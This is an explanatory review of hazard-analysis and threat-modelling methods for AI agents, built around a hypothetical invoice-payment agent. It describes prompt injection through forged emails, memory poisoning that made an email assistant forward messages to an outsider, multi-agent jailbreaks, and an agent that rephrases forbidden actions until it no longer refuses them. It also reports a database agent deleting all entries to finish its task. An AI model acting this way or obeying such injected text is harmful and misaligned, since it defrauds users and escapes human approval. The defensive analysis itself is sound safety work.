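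A similar reversal appears in a worked example from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies a version of FMEA to a self-driving factory vehicle. An attack on the vehicle's sensors, which could stop it detecting a real obstacle, got the maximum severity of 10 and a total of 160. A planning failure whose listed effects were poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys got a severity of 7 but a higher total of 168.

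An easy precaution is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. The car industry's newer FMEA standard replaces that score with a high, medium or low priority for action. Both changes affect whether anyone fixes a failure such as the forged email, but not whether FMEA finds it.

### HAZOP on one function

HAZOP starts from deviations rather than failures. The team chooses part of the system, states what it should do, and combines that with a guide word such as "no" or "more" to describe a deviation. The team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that the guide words are meant to start a discussion.

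*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) combines "no" with "action" for an underwater robot, which describes a robot that does nothing. This is a hazard because the current may carry the robot into a dangerous area. One possible cause of the inaction is that a sensor has stopped sending data, so the analysts suggest adding a second sensor of a different kind.

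For the payment agent, take the function "update supplier record". The intention is that when a supplier changes bank, the agent puts the new details in that supplier's record before the next payment. Four guide words give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent doesn't update the record | The new details are in an attachment it can't open | The payment goes to a closed account and the supplier waits |
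| More | The agent updates other suppliers' records too | Two suppliers have similar names | One supplier receives another's money |
| Reverse | The agent puts old details back | It rereads an earlier email after the clerk has corrected the record | The next payment goes to the account the clerk removed |
| Late | The agent updates the record after paying | It handles invoices before other emails | The payment goes to the old account |

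"Reverse" is the most useful of the four. Suppose the clerk discovers a forged email and restores the supplier's real account. If the email is still in the agent's inbox, the agent may process it again and put the thief's account back. This could be worse than the original mistake because the clerk thinks the problem is over. Someone filling in the FMEA table could have thought of this, but the table doesn't prompt them to.

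Another common guide word, "other than", leads directly to the forged email, which none of the four words does. It raises the possibility that the details come from someone other than the supplier. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that results become questionable when a team uses too few guide words or too many. It adds that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so a lot depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study.

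### Guide words adapted for AI

Chambers added new guide words for the factory vehicle, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Applying "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensors revealed a deviation in which the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits something. "Drift" revealed another, in which the vehicle's performance gets worse as its surroundings change.

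The traditional word "reverse" doesn't specify what might go wrong, whereas the new word "overconfidence" names a fault that AI researchers already know about. Adding such words moves HAZOP closer to a threat catalogue. This may be worthwhile for a team with little experience of AI. "Drift", for instance, could well lead someone to notice that the payment agent's notes gradually cause it to skip its phone calls. Chambers calls the worksheets conceptual and doesn't report whether the new words helped find anything that the old ones missed.

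Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use a second set of adapted guide words to test whether the person who approves an AI system really understands it. Their example is an invented robotics company considering a coding agent. In one of their tests, the decision-maker applies the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" to a description of the agent and its surroundings. They have 90 minutes, without help from software, to come up with objections to the safety argument that nobody has yet recorded. To pass, the decision-maker needs at least two objections that an expert finds new and credible.

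The words would probably be useful for finding risks as well. For the payment agent, "assumed" might reveal that everyone takes for granted that the clerk checks account numbers. But Barrett and colleagues have devised the tests without yet trying them on anyone. During the project, the team found some of the gaps in the company's safety argument a different way, by comparing it with official British guidance written about human insiders. The argument had ignored the possibility that the agent could influence employees or help an outsider gain access.

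### An audit agent with 100 planted errors

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an early-stage agent that helps auditors look for bills a company hasn't recorded. The study had a known set of errors to find, which is rare in this field. But it used ideas from FMEA to sort findings from a running system, not to identify risks in advance. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, whose business is making agents reliable, and the paper recommends that organisations start monitoring early.

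The team created 120 bundles of documents for fictional manufacturers, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They planted one error in each of 100 bundles, using five types of error, including wrong totals and impossible dates, at four levels of difficulty. The agent ran 220 times, twice for each of those 100 companies (once with the error and once without) and once for each of the other 20, without an error. Automatic monitors then checked the records of each run for anything unusual.

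The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but these looked the same whether or not a run contained a planted error. The agent had two defects in how its stages connected, which the team already knew about. One stage identified each document's type but didn't pass this on, so the next stage read every document as an invoice. The stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, and approved everything. The agent reported no problems in any document, and its constant misreading hid any trace the planted errors might have left in the monitors' data.

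Boston and colleagues sorted the findings by severity, using four levels adapted from a US military standard. The 243 findings at the second-highest level, "critical", went to people, and the 10,210 at the third, "marginal", went to automatic tracking. There were no findings at the other two levels. The team presents this split as a 43-fold reduction in work. The method they describe also considers probability and exposure, but the experiment used severity alone.

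This figure is less impressive than it sounds. According to a footnote, 220 of the 243 critical findings sent to people were false alarms from a fault in the test setup, which counted hidden macOS files as missing documents. That leaves 23. Meanwhile, 10,057 findings about documents that the agent had read in the wrong format were rated marginal, a level meant for "degraded but usable results", so nobody had to read them, even though they were evidence of a defect that had crippled the agent.

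Boston and colleagues do treat that defect as something to fix first. They could identify it because every run produced about 46 such findings, with almost no variation. They couldn't have identified it from the severity ratings, because each finding was rated separately. One misread document is a minor problem, but an agent that misreads most of its documents is no use to an auditor.

### Other applications to agents

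Other published work on agents mostly borrows FMEA's format. Pan and colleagues present an "AI-FMEA" table of 12 failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls. Besides faults in the model, it covers outdated or poisoned memory, facts that get lost as agents pass on summaries, and agents that break out of a test environment. One suggested sign of bad memory is an unsupported assertion that keeps coming back, which would be sensible to look for in the payment agent's notes. But the table has no scores and describes AI systems in general.

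*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also lists agent failures, such as runaway use of computing resources, and rates the severity of its examples. The ratings are the authors' own illustrative judgements and take account of how far the harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, how much freedom the agent had and whether the problem could be detected in time. Both works are closer to threat catalogues than to hazard analyses, because writing them did not require examining a particular agent.

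Gutfraind and Bier recommend both HAZOP and a version of FMEA for systems built on language models, and say this version of FMEA is either uncommon in AI or entirely new to it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA because these methods take time and require experienced safety engineers.

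Papers in which a language model helps to write an FMEA of something else are easier to find than FMEAs of agents. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had specialists use four models to suggest failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such work, reports that language models speed up the writing but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. These papers contain little about what an FMEA would find in an agent.

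### Does an agent have a fixed list of functions?

The standard objection to FMEA and HAZOP is that they assume a system's functions are known in advance and its risks come from failing parts. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes an alternative for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, argues that starting from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift" "fundamentally fails", because the user's instructions create the robot's behaviour during operation. For example, lifting a cushion and lifting a pan of hot oil are the same function but carry very different risks.

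How serious this is depends on the agent's tools. Suppliers can write anything to the payment agent, but the agent can respond only by changing a record, making a payment, sending a message or writing a note. An analyst can list those actions without predicting every email. For an agent that can run any code it writes, the action "run code" covers almost everything the agent might do, and guide words such as "more" and "reverse" don't narrow that down much.

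The objection about failing parts applies more to FMEA than to HAZOP, because HAZOP looks for deviations, which can occur when nothing is broken. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, though no component seems to have failed on its own. They respond by extending FMEA to cover the connections between parts, memory, and the agent's behavior.

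Defining functions for a whole workflow helps in a similar way. In one example, a supplier's reminder arrives under a new invoice number, so the company pays the same bill twice. If the agent's function is "pay each new invoice number once", it has done that. But if the function of the whole workflow is "pay each bill once", applying the guide word "more" gives a bill paid twice. The team would then look for causes, and someone who knows how suppliers send reminders could well think of this one. In the audit agent, "tell the next stage what type of document this is" would also have been a function, and the guide word "no" would have pointed to the defect.

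The clinical FMEA in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* already works partly like this. It treats the AI model as one step in a patient's care, so a faulty output appears again in the next step as a reason a doctor might misinterpret the data. An analyst can then trace a problem from one step to the next.

Checking pairs of parts makes the analysis much longer. The payment agent has eight parts: the model, its instructions, its memory, three tools, the clerk and the nightly reviewer. Up to 28 pairs of these might affect each other, and applying five guide words to all 28 would make 140 questions. Even then, the analyst has to imagine the interactions, as Rismani and colleagues say of methods that divide a system up. The double payment involves the supplier's billing software, which isn't among the eight parts because the company doesn't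 own it.

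## What does STPA find when an agent is treated as part of a system of control?

Analysts use FMEA and HAZOP to look for failures and deviations, and STPA to look for inadequate control, which can cause an accident even when every part works. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software in particular rarely breaks, and instead causes losses while doing what its developers intended.

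Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this of such sensitive sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. An engineer who listed every way the sensors could break could still have missed this problem, because the false signals were expected behaviour.

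In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or machine that gives commands to achieve a goal. It bases those commands on its picture of the system, which it updates from feedback but which may be wrong. In the payment agent's case, the clerk and the agent are both controllers.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The first of STPA's four steps is to list losses and hazards. For the payment agent, the losses might be that the company loses money and that a supplier gets paid late. Three hazards could lead to these losses: a supplier record holds someone else's bank details, a payment is ready to go out for a bill the company has already paid, or a bill is overdue. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "each supplier record holds only that supplier's bank details".

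Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage. An analyst who wrote the hazard as "the agent believes a forged email" would probably search only for forgeries and miss the misread digit.

The next step is to draw a diagram of commands and feedback, called the control structure. Here is the payment agent's, as a table with the highest authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback and other information |
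|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the approval limit and the agent's instructions | None specified |
| Clerk | Approve or reject payments above €1,000; correct supplier records | The agent's requests for approval |
| Agent | Change a record, make a payment, send a message, write a note | Records, notes and suppliers' emails |
| Nightly reviewer | None | The agent's logs |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, and here it does. The nightly reviewer sees the logs but can't give any commands. The system's description also doesn't specify who reads the reviewer's flags, so it could flag a theft every night for a month without anyone stopping the agent.

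Including a command in the diagram doesn't assume that anyone will obey it. This suits agents, which can break the rules in their prompts.

### Four ways for one command to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for conditions in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen. For the command "clerk approves payment", they give these results:

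| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The clerk doesn't give it | A genuine €5,000 invoice reaches its due date without approval |
| The clerk gives it | The clerk approves a payment while the supplier's record holds a thief's account |
| The clerk gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clerk approves a payment first and confirms the supplier's new bank details afterwards |
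| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The clerk accepts one invoice without an order number, and the agent treats this as permission for later ones |

Each entry has to include the condition that makes the command unsafe, because approving payments is the clerk's job and is not unsafe in itself. The condition must describe the actual situation, not what the clerk believes, because a false belief is a cause of the unsafe command, and causes come in the last step.

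The last row of the table applies because the agent keeps notes, and a note can turn a single approval into a standing one. An analyst could easily miss this. Leveson and Thomas apply "too soon or too long" only to commands that have a duration, such as pressing a brake, so an analyst could reasonably mark it "not applicable" to a single approval. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to double-check every "not applicable", which is good advice for an agent with a memory.

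### Tracing an unsafe approval to its causes

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Why would the clerk approve a payment while the record holds a thief's account? Here are some possible causes:

- The approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the account number changed yesterday.
- The clerk wrongly believes that the agent confirms new bank details with the supplier.
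- The nightly reviewer flags the change at 2 a.m., ten hours after the clerk approved the payment.
- The office procedure tells the clerk to compare the amount with the invoice, and doesn't mention the account.

The four causes are missing feedback, a wrong picture of the system, a delay, and a bad rule for making the decision. Each has a different remedy, and telling the clerk to be more careful would not fix any of them.

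Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case at an Austrian university, where pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so the pilots went on pressing. The best solution was to give them the missing feedback, rather than train them or buy stronger pedals.

The analyst also has to consider how a safe command can still lead to harm. Suppose the clerk approves a correct payment, but the agent then processes a forged email, changes the account number and sends the money to the new account. The clerk made no mistake, and a better approval screen wouldn't have helped. To prevent this, the approval has to lapse if the account number changes. The FMEA and HAZOP tables for this agent didn't include this failure, though a careful team could have found it with either method.

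Finally, the analyst asks whether something could happen as if a controller had commanded it. Here the analyst finds that the agent could split the €3,000 invoice into four payments, and the whole sum would go out as if the clerk had approved it. Finding this gap doesn't require deciding why an agent would split an invoice. To cover deliberate attacks, Leveson and Thomas add just one question, which is how an adversary could forge, alter, intercept or block each command and piece of feedback.

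### Turning hazards into rules for tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose turning the results of STPA into rules that software outside the model enforces. Their example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, update an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

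Doshi and colleagues begin, as STPA usually does, by defining losses in terms of what people value. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt news of changes. The agent must therefore leave private information out of emails unless the user authorises it, and must promptly tell everyone attending about any change.

The next task is to make the requirements precise, because a program can't enforce a rule about "private information" without a definition. An event's details count as private from anyone who isn't attending it, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each update, the agent must email every attendee. The program then blocks each action, requires it, allows it without asking, or asks the user to confirm it.

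For this to work, the program needs information on what each tool can do, which data is confidential and which sources are trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels for all three to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

The payment agent could use similar rules. Suppliers' emails would carry the label "untrusted", and the program would stop any untrusted text from reaching the bank details in a record until the clerk confirmed it. The rule would work even if the model treated a forged email as real, as long as the clerk phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

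Doshi and colleagues have built a formal model of this design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an email when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This is strong evidence that the rules work, but only for those tools and only if the labels are right. If someone labels the medical appointment as public, the program will let it through. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls, or tested the process on a wider range of real tools.

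Rules can also conflict. One cautious option the paper mentions is to ban the agent from sending emails once it has listed the user's events. But another rule requires it to email the attendees after moving a meeting, and it presumably has to list events to notice a scheduling clash, so it couldn't obey both rules.

The paper's advance is in what happens after someone has found a hazard, and it is weaker evidence about finding hazards. Its two requirements are illustrations, and it doesn't count the hazards that the process found or missed. As described, its version of STPA also goes straight from losses to unsafe behaviour, without a control structure or the four ways a command can be unsafe. Someone using a checklist with a question about privacy might well have identified the same leak.

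*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also derives rules from hazards. It applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and treats the model, the checks on its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The analysis led to 29 principles, each tied to a place in the code that enforces it. The list resembles a principle checklist, but every item comes from a hazard in that particular tool.

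### PHASE and three earlier AI systems

Earlier applications of STPA to AI mostly concerned systems that weren't agents. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), for example, applies it to a language model that answers questions about military orders, which can be more than 100 pages long. Schulker turned to STPA because there was plenty of general advice on AI safety, including lists of principles, but it was hard to tell what mattered for this tool.

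*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) developed a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) by applying STPA to three cases. The first was a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The second was a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. In the third, artists used image generators to sketch scenes for a video.

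Rismani did the analysis with help from people who knew the systems, and the co-authors reviewed it. Each case had three parts, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, each with its own control structure. The analysis found 33 unsafe control actions for the sepsis model and 47 for the image generators, of which 22 were in preparing the data, 16 in combining the models and 9 in use. Each part took 10 to 12 hours to analyze.

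Many of these were problems between people. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them after the product team had filtered the training images. The product team also got no feedback from the filter that checked finished images. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues point out that the model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor misunderstood its warnings or trusted them too much.

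One difficulty was deciding who controls whom. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it is in effect a command if the hospital requires them to use it. Rismani and colleagues drew a diagram for each arrangement, with two commands to analyse in one and three in the other. So a hospital can create a new unsafe control action by changing its policy, even if nobody changes the model.

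They also had trouble setting boundaries. People can use an image generator for almost anything, so "use" was too vague for the analyst to tell who could prevent a given harm. They narrowed the use they analyzed to making one video for one client. They acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the result, and that commands and feedback don't describe well how people decide things together or influence each other socially.

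PHASE is good evidence that a trained analyst can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. It isn't a test of whether STPA finds more risks, because the same person did the analyses and judged what the analyses had achieved, although experts and published research provided a check. None of the cases was an LLM agent, though the insulin system acts without a person approving each dose.

More recent work applies STPA to the most advanced AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used the method to find causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the danger that people lose control of AI systems.

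### Agents as unreliable workers

Safety engineers assume people will make mistakes and design the surrounding system to prevent, catch or limit them. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) at Battelle, an American research organisation, propose treating AI agents the same way. They accept that training can improve a model's behaviour but doubt that it can ever guarantee good behaviour, so they want more focus on the agent's surroundings.

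The "dirty dozen" is a list of 12 well-known causes of human error, and researchers have suggested an equivalent of each for agents. The equivalent of pressure is putting speed before accuracy. Something like fatigue occurs when a task requires more information than the agent can process, and the agent may then lose track of earlier instructions. For example, after several hundred invoices, a payment agent might lose track of an instruction to confirm new bank details.

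Bellay and colleagues also warn that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase the action several times until the agent no longer recognises it as forbidden. A safeguard that relies on the model's refusal therefore has to work for every rephrasing. This is a good argument for rules that the model can't override, like those Doshi and colleagues propose.

The suggested safeguards include separate agents for data-heavy tasks, a critic that examines a whole plan for harmless steps that add up to harm, and tools that check whether a request is reasonable. For example, the payment tool could refuse to pay the same supplier the same amount twice in a month, whatever the agent had concluded. This would stop the double payment caused by a reminder with a new invoice number. It would also delay legitimate payments to a supplier that bills the same amount twice a month, so someone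 would have to handle the exceptions.

This is a short ideas paper, and Bellay and colleagues don't apply their proposal to a real system or test it. Their 12 causes could help an analyst explain, in the last step of STPA, why an agent might give an unsafe command. But the list is closer to a threat catalogue than to a hazard analysis.

### Is STPA complete?

Leveson and Thomas call their list of four ways a command can be unsafe "provably complete". This is plausible as a claim about categories, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The payment agent has four commands, so an analyst has only 16 combinations to consider.

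The hard part is thinking of the conditions. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions affect whether a payment is safe, such as whether the goods have arrived and whether the account number is right. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which is more than anyone will write out. If the analyst never thinks to ask whether the company has already paid the bill under another invoice number, none of the combinations will include that condition.

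STPA offers some help here. Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs from the information it must have to do its job. To pay each bill once, the payment agent needs information about which bills the company has paid, but it only has information about which invoice numbers it has paid. An analyst who notices the difference can find the double payment without knowing how the supplier's billing software works. This is an advantage over imagining how each pair of parts might interact.

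An analyst can trace causes only through what the control structure includes, so the handbook goes too far when it claims that including software and human operators ensures the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram of the sepsis warning in use to keep it simple, though they thought both would probably be involved. Their analysis therefore couldn't show what happens when a nurse sees a baby getting worse and the system gives no warning.

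For the insulin system, the diagram of the device likewise showed the patient only as someone who receives insulin and supplies glucose readings. All seven loss scenarios for that part concern the design of the software or the equipment, and none involves a patient who feels ill and can't stop the pump.

Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to start with an incomplete diagram and improve it as they find gaps. They also report that in some comparisons the analysts weren't told about an accident, and only STPA found its cause. A test like that could show how much STPA covers, but their handbook doesn't describe the cases. Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools were only beginning.

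### When the control structure changes during a run

Even a complete diagram can go out of date while an agent is working. The payment agent has a fixed set of tools, so its control structure changes only when the company changes it. But suppose the company lets it start helper agents. At the end of the month, the agent gives a helper 200 record changes to make, along with the suppliers' emails but not the rule about confirming new bank details. The helper is a controller that no analyst has considered. The clerk doesn't know it exists, and the only feedback it sends is a message that the work is done.

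Rismani and colleagues advise updating the analysis when the control structure changes. Analysing one part of the image generators took at least ten hours, so this is practical if engineers add a tool every few months, but not if an agent creates and shuts down ten helper agents in an afternoon.

The simplest solution is to keep the structure fixed. The company could forbid helpers and accept that the work will take longer. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

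An analyst can also draw the diagram in less detail. Leveson and Thomas often group two or three pilots as a "flight crew". An analyst could draw one box for "any agent that can change a supplier record", and require the clerk's confirmation for every change those agents make. If the record system enforces this, the number of agents in the box doesn't matter. The drawback is that the diagram no longer shows what happens between the agents in the box, including the payment agent's failure to pass on the rule.

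The company could also monitor the assumptions behind the diagram. Leveson argues that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions that a safe design depended on. She recommends identifying those assumptions during the hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. One assumption here is that only one agent can change supplier records. A program could check this before every change and stop the work if it found a second agent that could change them.

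*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticises safety rules based on STPA because engineers have to list the hazards at design time. It proposes instead checking each action against a set of policies and the current state of the system just before the action takes effect. This check would apply to a helper as well as the original agent. But someone still has to write the policies in advance, and they are unlikely to write one for a hazard nobody has thought of.

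## What does red-team threat modelling find by taking the attacker's side?

To cover deliberate attacks, an analyst using STPA also asks how an attacker could interfere with each command and piece of feedback. In threat modelling, the analyst starts with what an attacker could want from a system and how they could get it, usually working on paper and often before the system exists. Red teaming means testing a running system by trying to make it fail.

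Testers can use a threat model to choose which attack routes to try first. Without one, they may try a hundred versions of one attack on the inbox and never look at the agent's notes. Their tests then show which routes work, which may keep a company from spending months guarding against an attack that its agent would have ignored. Testers may also come across a route missing from the threat model, which the analyst then adds.

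### A threat model of the payment agent's inbox

The analyst first asks what is worth protecting. For the payment agent, that includes the company's money, the bank details in supplier records, the agent's notes and the logs that the nightly reviewer reads.

The next question is where outside input enters. Anyone who knows the address can send an email, and its text goes straight to the model that decides what to do. Records and notes can also contain outside text, because the agent copies things into them from emails.

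Possible attackers include a fraudster posing as a supplier, a real supplier that pads its bills, and a dishonest employee. The fraudster can only send messages, the supplier already has a trusted record, and the employee may be able to edit records directly.

Finally, the analyst traces the path from entry to harm. The fraudster's email arrives, the agent believes it is genuine and changes the supplier's bank details, a real invoice falls due, and the agent pays it. If the invoice is for less than €1,000, nobody at the company sees any of this. The fraudster needs every step to work, so the company can protect itself by reliably blocking one, for example by requiring the clerk to phone the supplier before any change of bank details.

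STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, helps analysts to search more systematically. It is an acronym for six things an attacker might do:

| Category | Meaning | Question about incoming email |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Can the agent tell a supplier's email from an imitation? |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Can text in an email alter a record or a note? |
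| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Could the company show which email led to a change of bank details? |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | Could a reply reveal one supplier's prices to another? |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Could a flood of emails stop the agent paying genuine bills? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | Could a sender get the agent to do something that only the clerk may authorise? |

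The FMEA, HAZOP and STPA tables for this agent had no entry for leaked prices. An STPA analyst would have looked for that leak only if the list of losses had included a breach of confidentiality, whereas an analyst using STRIDE checks every system for leaks.

### What MAESTRO adds

STRIDE lists what an attacker can do. MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, lists where in an agent it can happen. It has seven layers, shown here with their rough equivalents in the payment agent:

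1. Foundation models: the language model that reads the emails
2. Data operations: the supplier records and stored notes
3. Agent frameworks: the software that plans steps and calls tools
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers and the connection to the bank
5. Evaluation and observability: the logs and the nightly reviewer
6. Security and compliance: passwords, permissions and the approval limit
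7. Agent ecosystem: the clerk, and any outside agents that suppliers use

An analyst can follow an attack from one layer to another. A forged email might mislead the model, leave a false note in the data layer and affect a payment months after the email is gone. Examining the fifth layer reminds the analyst to ask whether the attacker could also mislead the reviewer, which is another language model and reads logs that may quote the attacker's email.

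Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents because it treats a system as static and has no good way to represent reasoning. Their argument is only partly convincing, because "tampering" applies just as well to an agent's notes as to a database, and they acknowledge that other researchers have used STRIDE to identify prompt injection and abuse of privileges in applications built on language models. MAESTRO is probably useful mainly because it makes the analyst less likely to overlook the notes.

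### Ten threats to a network monitor

Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to a prototype they had built, an agent that watches network traffic for signs of trouble and adjusts its own settings. They listed ten threats:

- manipulated instructions
- manipulated goals
- corrupted reasoning
- false memories
- harmful use of critical tools
- exploited planning
- exhausted computing resources
- a poisoned knowledge base
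- compromised software from outside
- agents that exploit one another

Each threat's risk score is the product of its likelihood, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion scored 27, the maximum. Goal manipulation and knowledge-base poisoning scored lowest, at 9 each.

They tested two of the ten threats. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from an attack that floods a network. The time between the agent's dashboard updates rose from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. For knowledge-base poisoning, they added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded traffic for much longer than usual, and the huge files slowed its analysis. This second attack began in the data layer and ended up exhausting resources in the infrastructure layer, which is good evidence for looking across layers.

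It also raises doubts about the scores. Knowledge-base poisoning came joint last because Zambare and colleagues had rated it hard to exploit, but after the test they called it a low-effort attack. Both judgements could be right, because the testers edited the file themselves. They showed how easily an attacker with access could do damage, but not how an outsider would get access. A tester who planted a false note in the payment agent's memory would also skip the step of getting access. The scoring also multiplies ranks, a weakness it shares with FMEA. In a worked example, Zambare and colleagues describe a score of 9 as high priority, yet 9 is the lowest score they gave to any real threat.

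The layers are less clear-cut than they look, since the paper assigns four of the ten threats to different main layers in two of its tables. Memory manipulation, for instance, is under foundation models in one table and agent frameworks in the other. The inconsistency needn't stop anyone from finding a threat, but it could cause trouble in a company that makes a different team responsible for each layer.

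The other eight threats remain predictions. Zambare and colleagues showed that MAESTRO is usable, but not whether it finds more threats than STRIDE, because they didn't run a STRIDE analysis of the same agent.

### Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures

Microsoft's AI red team had many more agents to learn from. In April 2025 it published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, which lists 27 kinds of failure. The team attacked Microsoft's own agents, reviewed code and threat models, and interviewed outside developers. Groups across the company then checked and refined the list (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025).

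Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Its entries describe effects and give example scenarios, but they omit the usual FMEA scores and cover agents in general, so the result is a threat catalogue.

They classify ten of the 27 failures as new to agents, and six of those ten are security failures. In five of the six, an attacker might take over an agent, add a hostile one, impersonate an existing one, corrupt the process that creates new agents, or divert the flow of work between agents. The sixth is a jailbreak (text that gets a model past its restrictions) that forms only as several agents pass messages, so a filter looking for known jailbreaks may miss it.

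The other four are safety failures, and none needs an attacker:

- Agents' messages to one another contain harmful language that a user later reads.
- An agent that has to balance people's interests favours some of them. In the example, a scheduling agent gives priority to staff in the United States, so colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours.
- An organisation forgets how to do work that it has handed over. In the example, the supplier of a bookkeeping agent goes out of business and nobody at the customer can produce the accounts.
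- An agent puts its task ahead of safety. In one example, an agent that has to add entries to a database runs short of space, and deletes all the existing entries.

The second and third resemble two harms that a principle checklist can reveal, the late payment of Polish suppliers and the loss of skills. They are similar because Bryan and colleagues based the scope of their safety failures on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, so part of this red team's catalogue comes from principles.

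All six new security failures are likely to occur mainly in systems with several agents. The payment agent's more pressing problems are among the 17 failures that other AI systems already had, such as poisoned memory, instructions hidden in outside content, and ways around human approval. A company that checked only the new failures would miss the forged email.

Bryan and colleagues also tested an email assistant that decided what to store in its memory. They sent it one email telling it to forward certain later emails to an outsider, followed by 30 ordinary emails, ten of which needed a reply about internal software. In the first trial, the attack worked in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. The testers then changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, and the attack's success rate rose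 to more than 80%.

A developer could easily make the same change to improve the assistant's work. The attack originally failed 60% of the time because of the assistant's forgetfulness, and fixing that made the attack twice as effective. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so ordinary quality checks would probably not have revealed the problem. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside validation before the assistant stores anything in memory. For the payment agent, the clerk could confirm each new note about a supplier.

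### Attacking a research assistant from the inside

When an attack on a whole agent fails, the tester often can't tell why. For example, if a tester hides an instruction in a document and the agent does nothing unusual, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the search tool may never have retrieved the document.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, get round this by inserting hostile text at a chosen point between two components and observing what happens at each later stage. They work at the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. Their wider framework includes software agents that attack a system, evaluate the results and defend it. They left a further agent, which would oversee the others, for future work.

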